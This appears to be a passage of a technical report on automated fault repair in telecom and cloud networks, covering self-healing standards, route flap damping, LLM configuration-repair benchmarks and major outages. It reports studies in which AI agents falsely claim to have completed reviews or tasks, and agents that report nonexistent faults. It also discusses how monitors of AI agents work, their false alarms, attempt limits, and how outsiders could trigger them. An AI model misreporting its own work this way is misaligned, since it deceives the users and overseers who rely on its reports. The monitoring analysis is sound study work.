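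EvidenceNet's checks on source and freshness would not have caught this error, because a reading from the Melbourne server would have been current and come from the right device. To catch it, the contract would also have had to compare the date with a clock outside the loop. Telstra has since moved to different time servers and added monitoring, according to its response, *What we've learned from the external investigation of our July outage*.

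### Establishing that an AI agent has finished

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested how far users can rely on an agent's own report of its work. They asked agents built on 12 models to review sets of files, all small enough for the models to read in full. A file counted as read if a single line unique to it reached the agent. Even by that standard, the agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of runs, and in 80.4% of those incomplete runs they either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed to have read everything missed planted errors at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had at least opened every file. Users therefore need evidence beyond the agent's report, whether or not the agent meant to deceive them.

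*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared customer-service agents' closing messages with the resulting database. Agents claimed success in 45% of the airline tasks they failed and 47% of the retail tasks they failed. In telecom, where a simulated customer could see whether the problem was fixed, they claimed success in 3% of failed tasks. This fits the idea that independent checks discourage false claims, but only the telecom tasks had such a check, and they may have differed from the others in other ways.

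Asking another language model to judge the work from its record gave poor results here. Advani tried five models with several prompts, and none scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The judges tended to believe confident closing messages.

A judge may do better if it looks at the result instead. In *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), agents controlled robot arms. Agents using Claude Opus 5.5 declared the task complete in 82% of their failed attempts, and those using GPT-6 Astra did so in 71%. A separate judge that saw only the last camera images the agent had received recognised 70% of the false claims from Claude Opus 5.5 and 81% of those from GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6 Astra, the judge was the same model starting afresh. In most cases, the agent had not looked again before declaring success.

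Bai and colleagues also tried checking individual grasps and placements and telling the agent which had failed. The share of failed attempts that the agent reported as successes fell only from 87.5% to 81.2%. Automatic retries lowered it to 75% but did not increase the number of tasks the robots completed. Every step can succeed while the task fails, just as two routers can each accept their settings yet never become neighbours.

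These experiments with agents, and EvidenceNet's, support judging success by evidence that something other than the agent collects after the last change. Suppose an agent has to cancel a flight and refund the customer. A separate program with read-only access could check the booking in the airline's database and the refund in the payment system. It should check again if the agent then makes another change. Telstra's outage also suggests, by analogy, that two sources aren't independent if one copies the other. If the agent writes "refunded" in a customer's notes, a dashboard that displays those notes doesn't confirm that the refund was made.

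This works best for tasks that leave a definite state in a system that someone else can query, such as bookings, payments, file transfers and router settings. Software development offers good but partial evidence. Someone can run the finished program on a clean computer with tests the agent could not edit, but the tests cover only the behaviour their writers anticipated. For a file review, logs can show which files the agent opened, but not whether it understood them.

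Evidence is scarcest for summaries, advice and research. Software can confirm that a quotation appears in its source, but not that a summary is fair. To test an agent that reviews documents, a company could use planted errors, as Smyth and colleagues did, much as a network operator sends test packets. It would hide a few known mistakes in the documents and count how many the agent reports. If the agent finds only six of ten, it has probably missed real mistakes too. Other results take too long to appear. A customer may phone again three weeks after an agent "resolved" a complaint, long after the company had to decide whether to count the case as closed.

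## Detecting and repairing faults automatically

When measurements show that a service is failing, the operator can send an engineer or let software attempt a repair. *Self-Healing in Emerging Cellular Networks* (Asghar et al.) reports that mobile operators can spend up to 1.7% of their revenue fixing problems caused by outages, and that relying on people to find and diagnose faults slows recovery. But software may restart working equipment if it misreads the measurements, and it may do more harm than the fault if it keeps retrying a failed repair.

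### The self-healing sequence

ETSI's *Telecommunication management; Self-Organizing Networks (SON); Self-healing concepts and requirements* (2017) describes a standard ten-step procedure. It is the European edition of TS 32.541, a specification by 3GPP, the partnership that sets standards for mobile networks. The right-hand column below applies the steps to a sleeping cell. A cell is the area that one radio on a mast serves, and engineers call it sleeping when the radio has stopped serving phones but has raised no alarm.

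| Step | General procedure | Sleeping cell |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Watch for trigger conditions | Software counts the calls in every cell |
| 2 | Start a healing process when one occurs | The cell has had no calls for 15 minutes on a busy afternoon |
| 3 | Gather more information | Software queries the radio and attempts a test call |
| 4 | Diagnose the fault and choose a repair | The radio answers commands but transmits nothing, so a restart may help |
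| 5 | Back up the configuration if needed | Software saves the cell's settings |
| 6 | Carry out the repair | Software restarts the radio |
| 7 | Evaluate the result | The test call fails again, so the process returns to step 3 |
| 8 | Fall back if the repair has failed | After a second failed round, software restores the saved settings |
| 9 | Report the result | An engineer receives a notice that the cell is still down |
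| 10 | Log what happened | The log lists both attempts and their results |

A stop condition ends the loop between steps 3 and 7. It can be a limit on the number of rounds or on the total time. Without one, software could keep restarting a radio with a broken amplifier all night.

The repair depends on the kind of fault. For software faults, the options include restarting, reloading a backup, going back to an older version and changing the configuration. If hardware fails, the system switches to a working spare. If there isn't one, it isolates the faulty part and anything that depends on it so that the fault can't spread.

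A restart can remove a symptom without revealing its cause. For example, if a program slowly uses up a radio's memory, restarting it restores service for a few days. Step 7 would record a success each time, and only someone reading the log would notice that the same cell restarts every nine days.

ETSI says operators should be able to confirm repairs before they happen, but also that self-healing should need minimal human intervention. Operators can enable or disable each self-healing function separately, so they might let software restart a radio at any time but require approval before it reloads the software of a whole site. If the system can't make the necessary changes itself, it should alert the operator that help is needed.

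### Covering the gap left by a failed cell

Even if the restart fails, software can reduce the harm. *Self-Healing*, a section of a textbook on mobile networks, describes how neighbouring cells can partly cover the gap by transmitting at higher power or reducing the downward tilt of their antennas. An antenna 30 metres above flat ground and tilted down by 6 degrees points at a spot about 285 metres away. At 3 degrees, the spot is about 570 metres away, so more of the signal reaches the failed cell's area. With either method, the neighbours must share their capacity among more phones, and their signals may interfere with cells further away.

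ETSI's procedure lets the operator list cells that the software may not adjust. The operator might protect a cell that serves a hospital, because extra phones from the next district could overload it.

When the failed cell recovers, the software has to remove the compensation, normally by returning every cell to its earlier settings. But if the failed cell's own configuration caused the outage, restoring that configuration would cause the outage again. And if engineers added a new cell nearby during the outage, the neighbours' old settings may no longer suit the area.

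### Finding one fault behind many alarms

If a digger cuts a fibre that serves 40 cells, every cell and the routers at both ends lose their connections, and more than 100 alarms arrive within a minute. Software that handled each alarm separately would restart 40 working radios.

Alarm correlation groups alarms that probably have the same cause. Software can look for alarms that began at about the same time, then use a map of dependencies, such as the assurance graph described by Claise and colleagues, to find something all the affected equipment relies on. Here that is the fibre, so the software can open one ticket for it and attach the other alarms to that ticket.

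Grouping can also hide a second fault. If one of the 40 radios broke a minute after the cut, its alarm would look like part of the same event. After the repair, the software should check whether every grouped alarm has cleared and diagnose any that remain. Correlation is especially hard when the cause and the symptoms are in different parts of the network that have separate management systems, such as the radio network and the core.

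### Why most alarms can be false

Consider an operator with 10,000 cells, of which 5 develop a real fault each day. A detector catches all 5, but also has a 1% chance per day of raising an alarm on a healthy cell. It sounds accurate, yet it produces about 100 false alarms a day:

False alarms = 9,995 × 0.01 ≈ 100

Share of alarms that are real = 5 ÷ (5 + 100) ≈ 4.8%

Only about one alarm in 21 is real, because healthy cells far outnumber faulty ones. If the base rate (how often faults occur) fell to one fault a day, only about 1% of the same detector's alarms would be real.

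With 20 false alarms for every real fault, an automatic repair is worthwhile only if the benefit of repairing a faulty cell is more than 20 times the harm of repairing a healthy one. A restart that interrupts service for five minutes would have to save more than 100 minutes of outage for each real fault. Sending a technician to all 105 cells would be far too wasteful, but a test call uses almost no resources and leaves the cell as it was. Repairs based on weak evidence therefore need to use few resources and be easy to reverse.

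A test call also helps separate real alarms from false ones. Suppose it fails at 95% of faulty cells and 2% of healthy ones. Among the 105 cells with alarms, it would fail at about 4.75 faulty cells and 2 healthy ones, so roughly 70% of the remaining alarms would be real and a restart would be much easier to justify. This assumes that the alarm and the test call go wrong independently, unlike Telstra's time servers.

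Operators can also make the detector less sensitive, for example by having it wait for 30 minutes without calls, instead of 15, before raising an alarm. This reduces false alarms in quiet areas but leaves people without service for 15 more minutes when the fault is real.

### Keeping a loop from oscillating

A loose connector may make a cell fail and recover every few minutes. If the software tilts the neighbouring cells' antennas to cover the gap each time, phones across the district will keep switching between cells. Each adjustment is correct when the software makes it, but users might get better service if the antennas stayed tilted.

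Routers have the same problem with unstable routes. When a link repeatedly fails and returns, BGP spreads each change to other networks, whose routers must recalculate their paths. *BGP Route Flap Damping* (Villamizar et al., 1998) describes a way for a router to temporarily stop using such a route. The method is meant to prevent sustained oscillation without delaying the recovery of routes that are usually stable.

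The router keeps a penalty for each route it learns from each neighbour. Each change, or flap, adds to the penalty, which then decays:

p(t) = p₀ · 2^(−t/H)

Here p₀ is the penalty immediately after the last change, t is the time since then, and H is the penalty's half-life. If the penalty passes the suppress threshold, the router stops using the route until the penalty falls below a lower reuse threshold. The gap between the two thresholds keeps the router from switching back and forth when the penalty is near either one.

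Mao, Govindan and colleagues (2002), in *Route Flap Damping Exacerbates Internet Routing Convergence*, list the default settings of Cisco's routers. A withdrawal adds 1,000 points, a change to a route's details adds 500, and a new announcement after a withdrawal adds nothing. The half-life is 15 minutes, the suppress threshold is 2,000 and the reuse threshold is 750. A route that a neighbour withdraws three times, two minutes apart, gathers these penalties:

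| Minute | Penalty before the withdrawal | Penalty after it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 912 | 1,912 |
| 4 | 1,743 | 2,743 |

The third withdrawal pushes the penalty over 2,000, so the router suppresses the route. The penalty then takes 15 × log₂(2,743 ÷ 750), or about 28 minutes, to fall to 750. During that time the router won't use the route, even if an engineer fixed the link a minute after the last failure. Another flap would extend the wait, up to one hour.

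### How damping delayed recovery

Mao and colleagues found that damping could suppress a route after a single failure. Suppose five networks each connect to the other four, and network 1 provides the route to a destination. When network 1 withdraws the route, network 5 still has older routes through its other neighbours. It hasn't yet received updates showing that these have also failed, so it tries them in turn.

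A sixth network, connected only to network 5, receives three changed paths and then a withdrawal. Under Cisco's settings, the penalties for these updates total just under 2,500 points, enough to suppress the route. If network 1 then restores the route, the sixth network will not use it for at least 15 minutes. In simulations with larger groups of networks, recovery after one withdrawal took up to an hour, compared with less than 30 seconds without damping.

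The penalty was meant to measure a route's instability, but it counted messages, and routers sent extra messages while searching for another path. Sites with many connections could be affected most, because they gave routers more paths to try. Pei, Massey and Zhang also found that damping worked as intended only when a route kept flapping, and that it delayed recovery after only a few flaps.

Many operators turned damping off. Pelsser, Bush and colleagues (2014), in *Making Route Flap Damping Usable*, proposed keeping the method but raising the suppress threshold. Their recommendation draws on a week of measurements from 2010:

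| Suppress threshold | Routes suppressed | Reduction in update messages |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (Cisco's default) | 13.16% | 47% |
| 6,000 | 1.32% | 19% |
| 12,000 | 0.22% | 11% |

Raising the threshold from 2,000 to 6,000 spared 90% of the suppressed routes and kept about two-fifths of the reduction in messages. This was possible because a few routes cause many of the messages. In the same experiment, 3% of routes accounted for 36% of them.

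Pelsser and colleagues also suggest a test mode that calculates penalties without suppressing anything, so operators can see what a threshold would do before they rely on it. They note that an attacker can fake flaps to get someone else's route suppressed. Seven years later, *BGPeek-a-Boo* (2021) reported that Cisco's routers still had damping off by default.

### What operators report

Most published figures on the benefits of self-healing come from the operators themselves. According to Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks*, China Mobile reports that its average time to repair faults and resolve complaints fell by 30%, and that it needs over 30% fewer back-office maintenance staff. It attributes both changes to its network operations centres reaching Level 4, the second-highest of six automation levels defined by the industry association TM Forum. China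 Mobile supplied these figures, which appear in a March 2026 TM Forum report.

A TM Forum case study likewise relies on China Mobile's companies in Guangdong and Zhejiang for its account of shorter repair times. DevTelecoms reports China Mobile executive Li Huidi's claim that automation saves 6,000 person-years of work annually. Li also described a system that traces and repairs faults across different parts of the network, with provincial pilots serving 110 million users.

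None of these accounts compares similar regions with and without the automation, so other changes may explain part of the improvement. Average repair time can also fall without any repair becoming faster. Suppose an operator records 100 faults a month, each taking two hours to fix, and a new detector adds 50 minor faults that each clear in five minutes. The average falls 32%, from 120 minutes to about 82, although the original 100 faults take as long to fix as before. There is no evidence that this happened at China Mobile, but it would be more useful to compare repair times for faults of the same kind.

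Other operators' results are mixed. Telkomsel reported a 6% shorter repair time and 12.6% less lost wireless traffic in a trial in eastern Indonesia. T-Mobile's chief technology officer said the company made about 30,000 antenna adjustments to keep customers connected during a winter storm in January 2026, but that number doesn't measure how many customers would otherwise have lost service. TM Forum considers its own tool for assessing levels of automation too subjective. Automation plausibly speeds up routine repairs, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

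### Language models that repair configurations

Conventional self-healing systems mostly choose from repairs that engineers prepared in advance. A language model can write a new repair, which might help with unfamiliar faults but makes the result harder to predict.

*Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 231 broken networks with 20 to 754 devices each. Its benchmark, Cornetto, inserts one to eight errors into a working configuration. The model receives a map of the network, the configuration files and a list of symptoms, such as "router A cannot reach this block of addresses", and proposes edits. Batfish then checks whether the edited network does everything the original did correctly.

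The fix score is the number of broken properties that the model restored, divided by the total number that were broken at the start or that the model broke. The regression rate is the number that the model broke, divided by the same total. If a network starts with 100 broken properties and a repair restores 60 but breaks 20 others, the fix score is 60 ÷ 120, or 50%, and the regression rate is 20 ÷ 120, or about 17%. A repair is a full success if it restores every broken property without breaking any others.

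| Model | Fix score | Regression rate | Full successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.8% | 8.6% | 25.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.4% | 11.3% | 24.2% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 44.2% | 3.5% | 24.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.2% | 13.9% | 18.6% |

GPT-5.2 restored the most properties, while Claude 4.5 Opus restored fewer but did less new damage. An operator might prefer Claude's result, since the engineers already working on the known fault aren't looking for a new one.

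The models performed worse as networks and their configurations grew. The average network had about 16,100 lines of configuration, and the inserted errors changed less than 1% of them. Yet showing a model only the faulty files usually made its repairs worse, because the other files contained information about how the routers worked together. When a network had several errors, models often found some of them and stopped. Newer models would probably score higher, and the tested models had only one attempt and couldn't see the effects of their edits.

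Asadli, Hoffman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks*, gave models more chances on the same 231 networks. Their agents could choose which files to read, make edits one at a time, run the verifier and undo every edit since the last successful check. These are the results for GPT-5 mini, where each step is one tool call:

| Method | Maximum steps | Fix score | Regression rate | Cost per task |
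|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 1 | 33.9% | 13.3% | $0.018 |
| Agent without verifier | 30 | 45.2% | 4.4% | $0.091 |
| Agent with verifier | 10 | 28.5% | 2.0% | $0.023 |
| Agent with verifier | 20 | 42.7% | 0.9% | $0.050 |
| Agent with verifier | 30 | 40.8% | 1.3% | $0.049 |

The verifier made repairs safer, though with a 30-step limit the agent fixed slightly less when using it. Allowing more than 20 steps brought no further benefit. For the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B, the regression rate rose with higher step limits, perhaps because the model lost track of its earlier work. Agents also tended to use all their steps instead of finishing early.

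The two models differed in how well they handled large amounts of configuration. GPT-5 mini reached its best fix score, 49.1%, when it received all the material at the start, whereas Qwen3.5-9B did better when it fetched files as needed. One rule for how much information to give an agent may therefore not suit every model.

The verifier in this experiment checked the same properties that determined the final score, and the researchers had extracted those properties from a configuration they knew to be correct. Real operators rarely have such a complete list, so the same agents would probably have higher regression rates on live networks than those reported above.

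### Faults reported on healthy networks

In both experiments, the model was told that something was broken. *FaulT-Bench* (Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues, 2026) also tests what happens when the network is healthy. Each of its 200 scenarios includes a ticket like those a helpdesk might receive. In 80, the ticket describes a real fault accurately. In 48, there is a real fault but the ticket names the wrong device or cause. In the remaining 72, the network is healthy and the ticket is mistaken.

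Three agents investigated each case with the same 22 tools. Claude Code, a coding agent, and SADE, which adds written procedures for diagnosing faults, both used Claude Sonnet 4.6. ReAct used GPT-5. Another language model graded the diagnoses from 0 to 1, mainly on whether they were correct.

The agents' average score was 0.93 when tickets were accurate. It was the same when tickets blamed the wrong device and fell only to 0.91 when they gave the wrong cause, because the agents could see the real fault for themselves. On healthy networks, the score was 0.82. Claude Code reported a nonexistent fault in 11% of the runs it completed there, ReAct in 16% and SADE in 24%. SADE's procedures seem to have given it more ways to find something suspicious. The agents usually established that the reported symptom was absent, but then kept looking until they found a harmless feature to blame.

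Tseng and colleagues then rewrote the mistaken tickets in different styles without changing the networks.

| Ticket about a healthy network | Completed runs that reported a fault | Runs with no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Technical, suspects a cause | 17% | 5% |
| Non-technical, certain of a cause | 16% | 9% |
| Non-technical, vague about the cause | 31% | 11% |
| Non-technical, unsure of a suspected cause | 35% | 19% |
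| The same, without names or addresses | 47% | 22% |

Confident mistakes in the tickets did little harm because the agents could test and disprove them, but vague complaints left the agents nothing definite to test. On the vaguest tickets, Claude Code ran out of turns in 49% of its runs and reported a fault in 74% of the runs it completed.

This problem is worse when few tickets describe real faults. Suppose an operator receives 1,000 tickets, of which 100 describe real faults, and an agent finds all 100 but also reports faults in 17% of the healthy cases. About 40% of its 253 reports would be real. If it reported faults in 47% of the healthy cases, the rate for vague tickets, only about 19% would be real. If the agent could also repair the faults it reported, most of its repairs would change working equipment.

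The agents only proposed repairs, so the experiment did not measure how many new faults those repairs would cause. Their proposals for real faults were mostly right, scoring an average of 0.95 when the ticket was accurate. The networks had only 4 to 32 devices, which may help explain why diagnosis looked so much easier than in Cornetto. The researchers also wrote the tickets themselves, and real helpdesk tickets may be vaguer or more detailed.

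### Monitors of AI agents

The false-alarm arithmetic applies to any detector, including one that watches AI agents. Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. A monitor catches all 10 but also flags 1% of the harmless actions. Staff would receive about 1,010 alerts a day, and 99% of them would be false. At three minutes per alert, reviewing them would take about 50 hours of staff time each day. Before using such a monitor, a company therefore needs to know how often it flags ordinary work, as well as how many planted attacks it catches.

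The response can depend on the strength of the evidence. After one weak alert, software might save a detailed log and hold the flagged action for a second check. If that check uses different evidence and also finds a problem, the software could suspend the agent's permission to use the tool involved. It would stop the agent and call a person only when the evidence was strong or the possible harm was severe. Stopping an agent can also cause harm. For example, an agent stopped after moving half the records in a database may leave both the old and the new copies incomplete. None of these experiments tested this kind of graded response on monitors, so the case for it rests on the arithmetic and on analogy with network repair.

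FaulT-Bench gives more direct evidence about language models that look for faults. A monitor that has to explain what went wrong in an agent's work may pick out something harmless, as the troubleshooting agents did. Monitors must be allowed to answer "nothing is wrong", and tests should include many harmless runs. A monitor may also do better with a specific question, such as "did the agent send customer data outside the company?", than with a request to look for anything suspicious. That last suggestion is an extrapolation, because the experiment varied complaints about networks, not instructions to monitors.

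Agents that repair their own mistakes need a limit on attempts. EvidenceNet allowed one round of repair, while GPT-5 mini kept improving for about 20 steps on Cornetto, so the right limit depends on the model and the task. When an agent reaches its limit, it could restore the last version that passed its checks and give a person a log of its attempts. Starting a fresh copy of the agent shouldn't reset the count, because that would make it easy to bypass the limit by accident.

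Route flap damping suggests, by analogy, that such a limit should count separate failures and not every symptom. If an expired password caused 50 failed tool calls in a minute, a rule that counted each call could lock the agent out for hours after someone renewed the password. An outsider could also do the equivalent of faking a flap, by sending documents designed to set off a monitor and so disabling an agent that a business relies on. Companies could borrow the test mode as well, running a new monitor for a few weeks without letting it stop anything and checking which actions it would have blocked.

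## Outages caused or prolonged by automatic recovery

Software that repairs a network needs the power to delete records, take servers out of use and disconnect equipment. In long outages at Amazon's cloud business and three telecom operators, such software or a built-in protection caused the damage or kept service from returning.

### How AWS's software deleted a live set of addresses

Many AWS services store their records in DynamoDB, an AWS database. Programs find DynamoDB by looking up its name in DNS, which returns the addresses of load balancers. These machines spread requests over the servers behind them. The list of addresses changes constantly as servers fail or AWS adds more, so AWS uses software to update it. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how this software failed in the Northern Virginia region on 19 October 2025.

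One program, the DNS Planner, regularly writes a plan that lists load balancers and how much traffic each should get. Another, the DNS Enactor, applies the plan to each of the service's names in turn. Three copies of the Enactor run independently in separate groups of data centres, so updates continue if one group fails. Before an Enactor starts applying a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. When it finishes, it deletes plans that are much older than the one it applied.

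That night, one Enactor was unusually slow because it had to keep retrying some of its updates. The plan numbers below are invented, but the order of events comes from AWS.

| Step | Slow Enactor | Fast Enactor | Plan in use for DynamoDB's main name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks that plan 100 is newer than plan 99, then starts | Has not started | 99 |
| 2 | Keeps retrying other names | Applies plan 140 to every name | 140 |
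| 3 | Reaches the main name and applies plan 100 | Starts its clean-up | 100 |
| 4 | Carries on | Deletes plan 100 because it is so old | None |

The slow Enactor's check was correct at the time, but plan 140 had since gone live. The clean-up job correctly identified plan 100 as old but did not allow for an old plan being in use. At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, all the addresses for the main name disappeared, and programs that needed a new connection to DynamoDB could no longer find it.

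The software could not repair this because deleting the active plan had left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented any Enactor from applying another plan. All three Enactors depended on the same damaged records, so having more than one didn't help. Engineers traced the problem to DNS by 12:38 a.m. and restored the addresses by hand at 2:25.

Either of two checks would probably have prevented the outage. The Enactor could have compared plan numbers in the same operation that replaced the addresses, so that the result could not go out of date. The clean-up job could have skipped any plan in use. AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactor worldwide and said it would fix the timing error and add protections against wrong plans before turning them back on.

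### Why overload outlasted the DNS fault

DNS was working again by 2:25 a.m., but customers had trouble starting new virtual servers until 1:50 that afternoon. AWS manages its physical servers through leases, which are temporary records that assign each server to a manager program. The managers renew a lease by checking on the server every few minutes, and these checks need DynamoDB. During the DNS failure the checks failed, so the leases gradually expired. Virtual servers that were already running kept working, but AWS could not start new ones on a physical server whose lease had expired.

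When DynamoDB returned, the managers tried to renew all the leases at once. There were so many that attempts timed out before the managers could complete them, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. This can go on indefinitely. Suppose the managers can handle 1,000 attempts a minute, each attempt expires after five minutes, and 100,000 are waiting. The first 5,000 succeed. The managers then spend 95 minutes on expired attempts, while their replacements join the back of the queue and expire there too. If the managers accepted only 4,000 at a time, each batch would finish in four minutes and all the servers would have leases in 100 minutes.

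AWS had no established procedure for this situation. At 4:14 engineers limited the incoming work and began restarting some of the managers, which emptied their queues. By 5:28 every server had a lease.

*Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) describes this general pattern. In a metastable failure, a temporary trigger pushes a system into a bad state, and the system's own behaviour keeps it there after the trigger has gone, so removing the original fault is not enough to end the failure. Bronson and colleagues note that such failures are much easier to explain afterwards than to predict. Their examples came from Facebook. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues later looked for others in public incident reports from organisations of many sizes, in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*.

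*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a simple case in which a server can handle 35 requests per time step and customers send 30. If a customer's software gets no reply within four steps, it sends the request again. If a brief surge leaves 100 requests waiting, a new request waits about three steps, so the software doesn't repeat it, and the server clears the queue in 20 steps. But if the surge leaves 200 waiting, a new request waits almost six steps, and the software repeats it. The server soon receives about 60 requests per step, half of them repeats, and the queue keeps growing even though customers make no more new requests than they did before the surge.

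Farahbakhsh and colleagues say that limiting how many times each customer can retry does not remove the danger. In their simulation, making customers wait longer after each failure does remove it, but also delays replies. They prefer to have the server answer first-time requests before repeats, so that repeats can't crowd out useful work.

### Health checks that removed working servers

The lease backlog had also delayed thousands of updates (AWS gives no exact number) in the program that distributes network settings to new virtual servers. A server cannot communicate until it has those settings. From 5:28 a.m., new servers could start, but many had no working connection yet.

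A separate system regularly tests the machines that AWS's Network Load Balancer uses and removes any that fail. During the outage, this system brought new servers into service before their network settings had arrived. Some tests then failed even though the load balancers and the servers behind them were healthy. The system removed those machines from DNS, put them back when the next test passed, and removed them again later.

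All this switching increased the load on the testing system. Its tests ran late, which triggered automatic failover, a mechanism that moves traffic away from an entire zone (a group of data centres) when the zone seems to have failed. This took healthy machines out of service and left some customers with too few to carry their traffic. AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52. At 9:36 engineers switched off automatic failover, which brought all the healthy machines back into use, and the connection errors stopped. Engineers turned failover back on at 2:09 p.m., after the supply of new servers had recovered.

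Automatic repairs also made some databases unavailable in Redshift, AWS's service for analysing large databases. Redshift's software replaces servers whose login credentials have expired. Because AWS could not start new servers, the replacements stalled, and customers could not query the affected databases. AWS restored the last of them at 4:05 a.m. on 21 October, nearly 14 hours after the main outage ended.

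Farahbakhsh and colleagues describe a similar failure at a large gaming company. A manager program kept a minimum number of servers active and monitored regular signals from each one. After several servers crashed, the remaining ones became so busy that they failed to send their signals. The manager put them to sleep and woke others to replace them. Servers went to sleep immediately but were slow to wake because virtual machines had to be set up. Once ready, the replacements had to carry the load of the sleeping servers, so they failed to send their signals too. The number of active servers kept rising and falling even after the crashed ones had recovered.

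Their redesigned manager delays each sleep command for longer than a server takes to wake plus the time the manager waits for a signal. If those times are 60 and 10 seconds, the delay must exceed 70 seconds. They prove that the cluster then returns to full strength after any temporary wave of crashes. The proof applies to a simplified model and needs a reliable estimate of the waking time, but the manager doesn't have to diagnose why the signals stopped. Waiting for the replacement would also have helped Redshift's customers if the old servers could still answer queries.

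### How much capacity a safeguard may remove

A simple calculation gives the number of servers that software can safely remove. Suppose a service has *n* servers, each able to handle *c* requests a second, and the total load is *L*. If the software removes *k* of them, the rest must still be able to carry the load:

(n − k) × c ≥ L, so k ≤ n − L/c

If ten servers can each handle 100 requests a second and the total load is 700, the software can remove at most three without overloading the rest. Removing a fourth leaves six servers with about 117 requests a second each. Those servers slow down and fail their health checks, so the software removes them too.

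Operators leave some room for surges. If no server should run above 80% of its capacity, each can carry only 80 requests a second, and the limit falls to 10 − 700/80 = 1.25, or one server. The limit also has to change with the load. At night, when the same servers carry 300 requests a second, the software could remove seven without the 80% cap. Failover between zones needs particular care because it removes all of a zone's servers at once. If 12 such servers stand in three zones of four and carry 900 requests a second, the limit without the cap is three, so losing any one zone would overload the other two.

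AWS announced a "velocity control" that would limit how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when failed health checks cause a zone failover. It gives no formula. A limit on speed alone would only delay the damage, since removing one server every ten minutes would still empty a group of ten in under two hours. A limit for each load balancer may also be too loose if several depend on the same servers.

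A limit might keep broken servers in use. Suppose eight of the ten servers in the example fail their checks at the same time.

| | Requests answered if the eight are broken | Requests answered if the checks are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all eight | 200 | 200 |
| Remove only three | 200 | 700 |

If the software removes all eight, the other two can answer at most 200 requests a second. If it stops at three, the remaining seven receive 100 requests each. The two that passed their checks still answer 200, and the other five answer 500 more if the checks were wrong. The limit therefore does no harm in this simple case, whether or not the checks were right. That would change if a broken server gave wrong answers, such as someone else's bank balance, because a customer might prefer an error message.

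Software can also check for spare capacity before it moves traffic. Cloudflare, which delivers traffic for many websites, did this when one of its network providers, CenturyLink, failed in 2020. Prince (2020) reports in *August 30th 2020* that Cloudflare's software checked the capacity available through other providers before rerouting traffic, to avoid overloading them. The check slowed failover in some of the 48 cities involved, but errors halved immediately and then fell to about a quarter of their peak. Most of the remaining errors involved websites that Cloudflare could reach only through CenturyLink.

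### Protection that disconnected everyone

AT&T's outage of 22 February 2024 shows what can happen when a safeguard has no limit of this kind. According to the FCC's *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings* (2024), an employee added a misconfigured piece of equipment to the mobile network at 2:42 a.m. Central time, without the required peer review. The next equipment along the path lacked controls that would have stopped the error, so it passed the resulting traffic further into the network. Three minutes later, the network entered "protect mode" to stop the fault from spreading, which cut off the systems that handle calls and 5G data from the radio towers and disconnected every device.

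AT&T removed the faulty equipment in about two hours, but took at least twelve to restore full service. The outage affected more than 125 million devices, and far more of them tried to register again at once than the registration systems could handle. Rogers had reduced the same problem in 2022 by limiting registrations. AT&T engineers cut off access to congested systems and restarted some of them. Registrations returned to normal at 12:30 p.m., but some emergency calls still failed during the afternoon. The FCC criticised AT&T for configuring its network to enter protect mode without preparing for the congestion that would follow.

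Protect mode may have prevented worse damage, so removing it would not necessarily have helped. A smaller barrier closer to the fault would have been better. The FCC concluded that proper controls on the next piece of equipment would have prevented the outage. Within 48 hours, AT&T searched its network for other equipment that lacked these controls.

Optus, an Australian operator, had such controls, but they all acted at once. *The Optus network outage*, a chapter of an Australian Senate committee report, traces the events from 4:05 a.m. on 8 November 2023. During a software upgrade at an exchange run by Optus's parent company, Singtel, traffic moved to another link and Optus's network received a large set of changed routes. These exceeded a preset limit on about 90 routers, which disconnected themselves from the core of the network to avoid overload. Around 10 million customers lost service.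 Staff had to restart about 100 devices at 14 sites, and Optus did not declare the outage over until 4 p.m.

Each router shut down to protect itself, and together the shutdowns cut off Optus's service. Optus had backup routes and equipment in many places, but all the routers had the same limit and received the same changes. iTnews' *Optus outage blamed on edge router default settings* reports that the limits were default settings. The Parliament of Australia's *Risk and resiliency* records the Optus chief executive's evidence that her team did not know about this fail-safe and that no review had identified the risk of all 90 routers shutting down together. Optus had finished its latest major review of the network's design the month before the outage, and it regularly ran 42 tests of its backups.

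Optus's routers disconnected themselves when they reached their limit on routes. Rogers's core routers had no such limit and crashed, with much the same result for customers. What a device does when it reaches a limit therefore matters as much as whether it has one. Ignoring the extra routes and keeping the old ones might have left some destinations unreachable while ordinary calls still worked. The Parliament of Australia's *Optus' response to the network outage* reports that Optus later reconfigured its gateway routers to stop large routing changes from spreading.

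### Safe states and emergency calls

A safe state is a condition that a system can fall back to without causing serious harm. For a machine tool, that may mean switching off. A phone network can't be safely switched off while people depend on it to call an ambulance.

A mobile phone that can't use its own operator's network can usually make an emergency call through another operator's. During AT&T's outage, more than 25,000 emergency calls still failed. Phones that could not register normally could reach 911 through another operator's tower, but not through one of AT&T's, because voice service there was down.

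At least 2,697 emergency calls failed at Optus, which had first reported 229. The Senate committee describes a likely reason, found by an Australian government review. Optus's 4G and 5G towers shut down automatically when they lost the core network, but some of its 3G towers stayed on the air. Those 3G towers couldn't carry calls, and their signal seems to have kept some phones from looking for another operator. If they had also shut down, more people would probably have got through.

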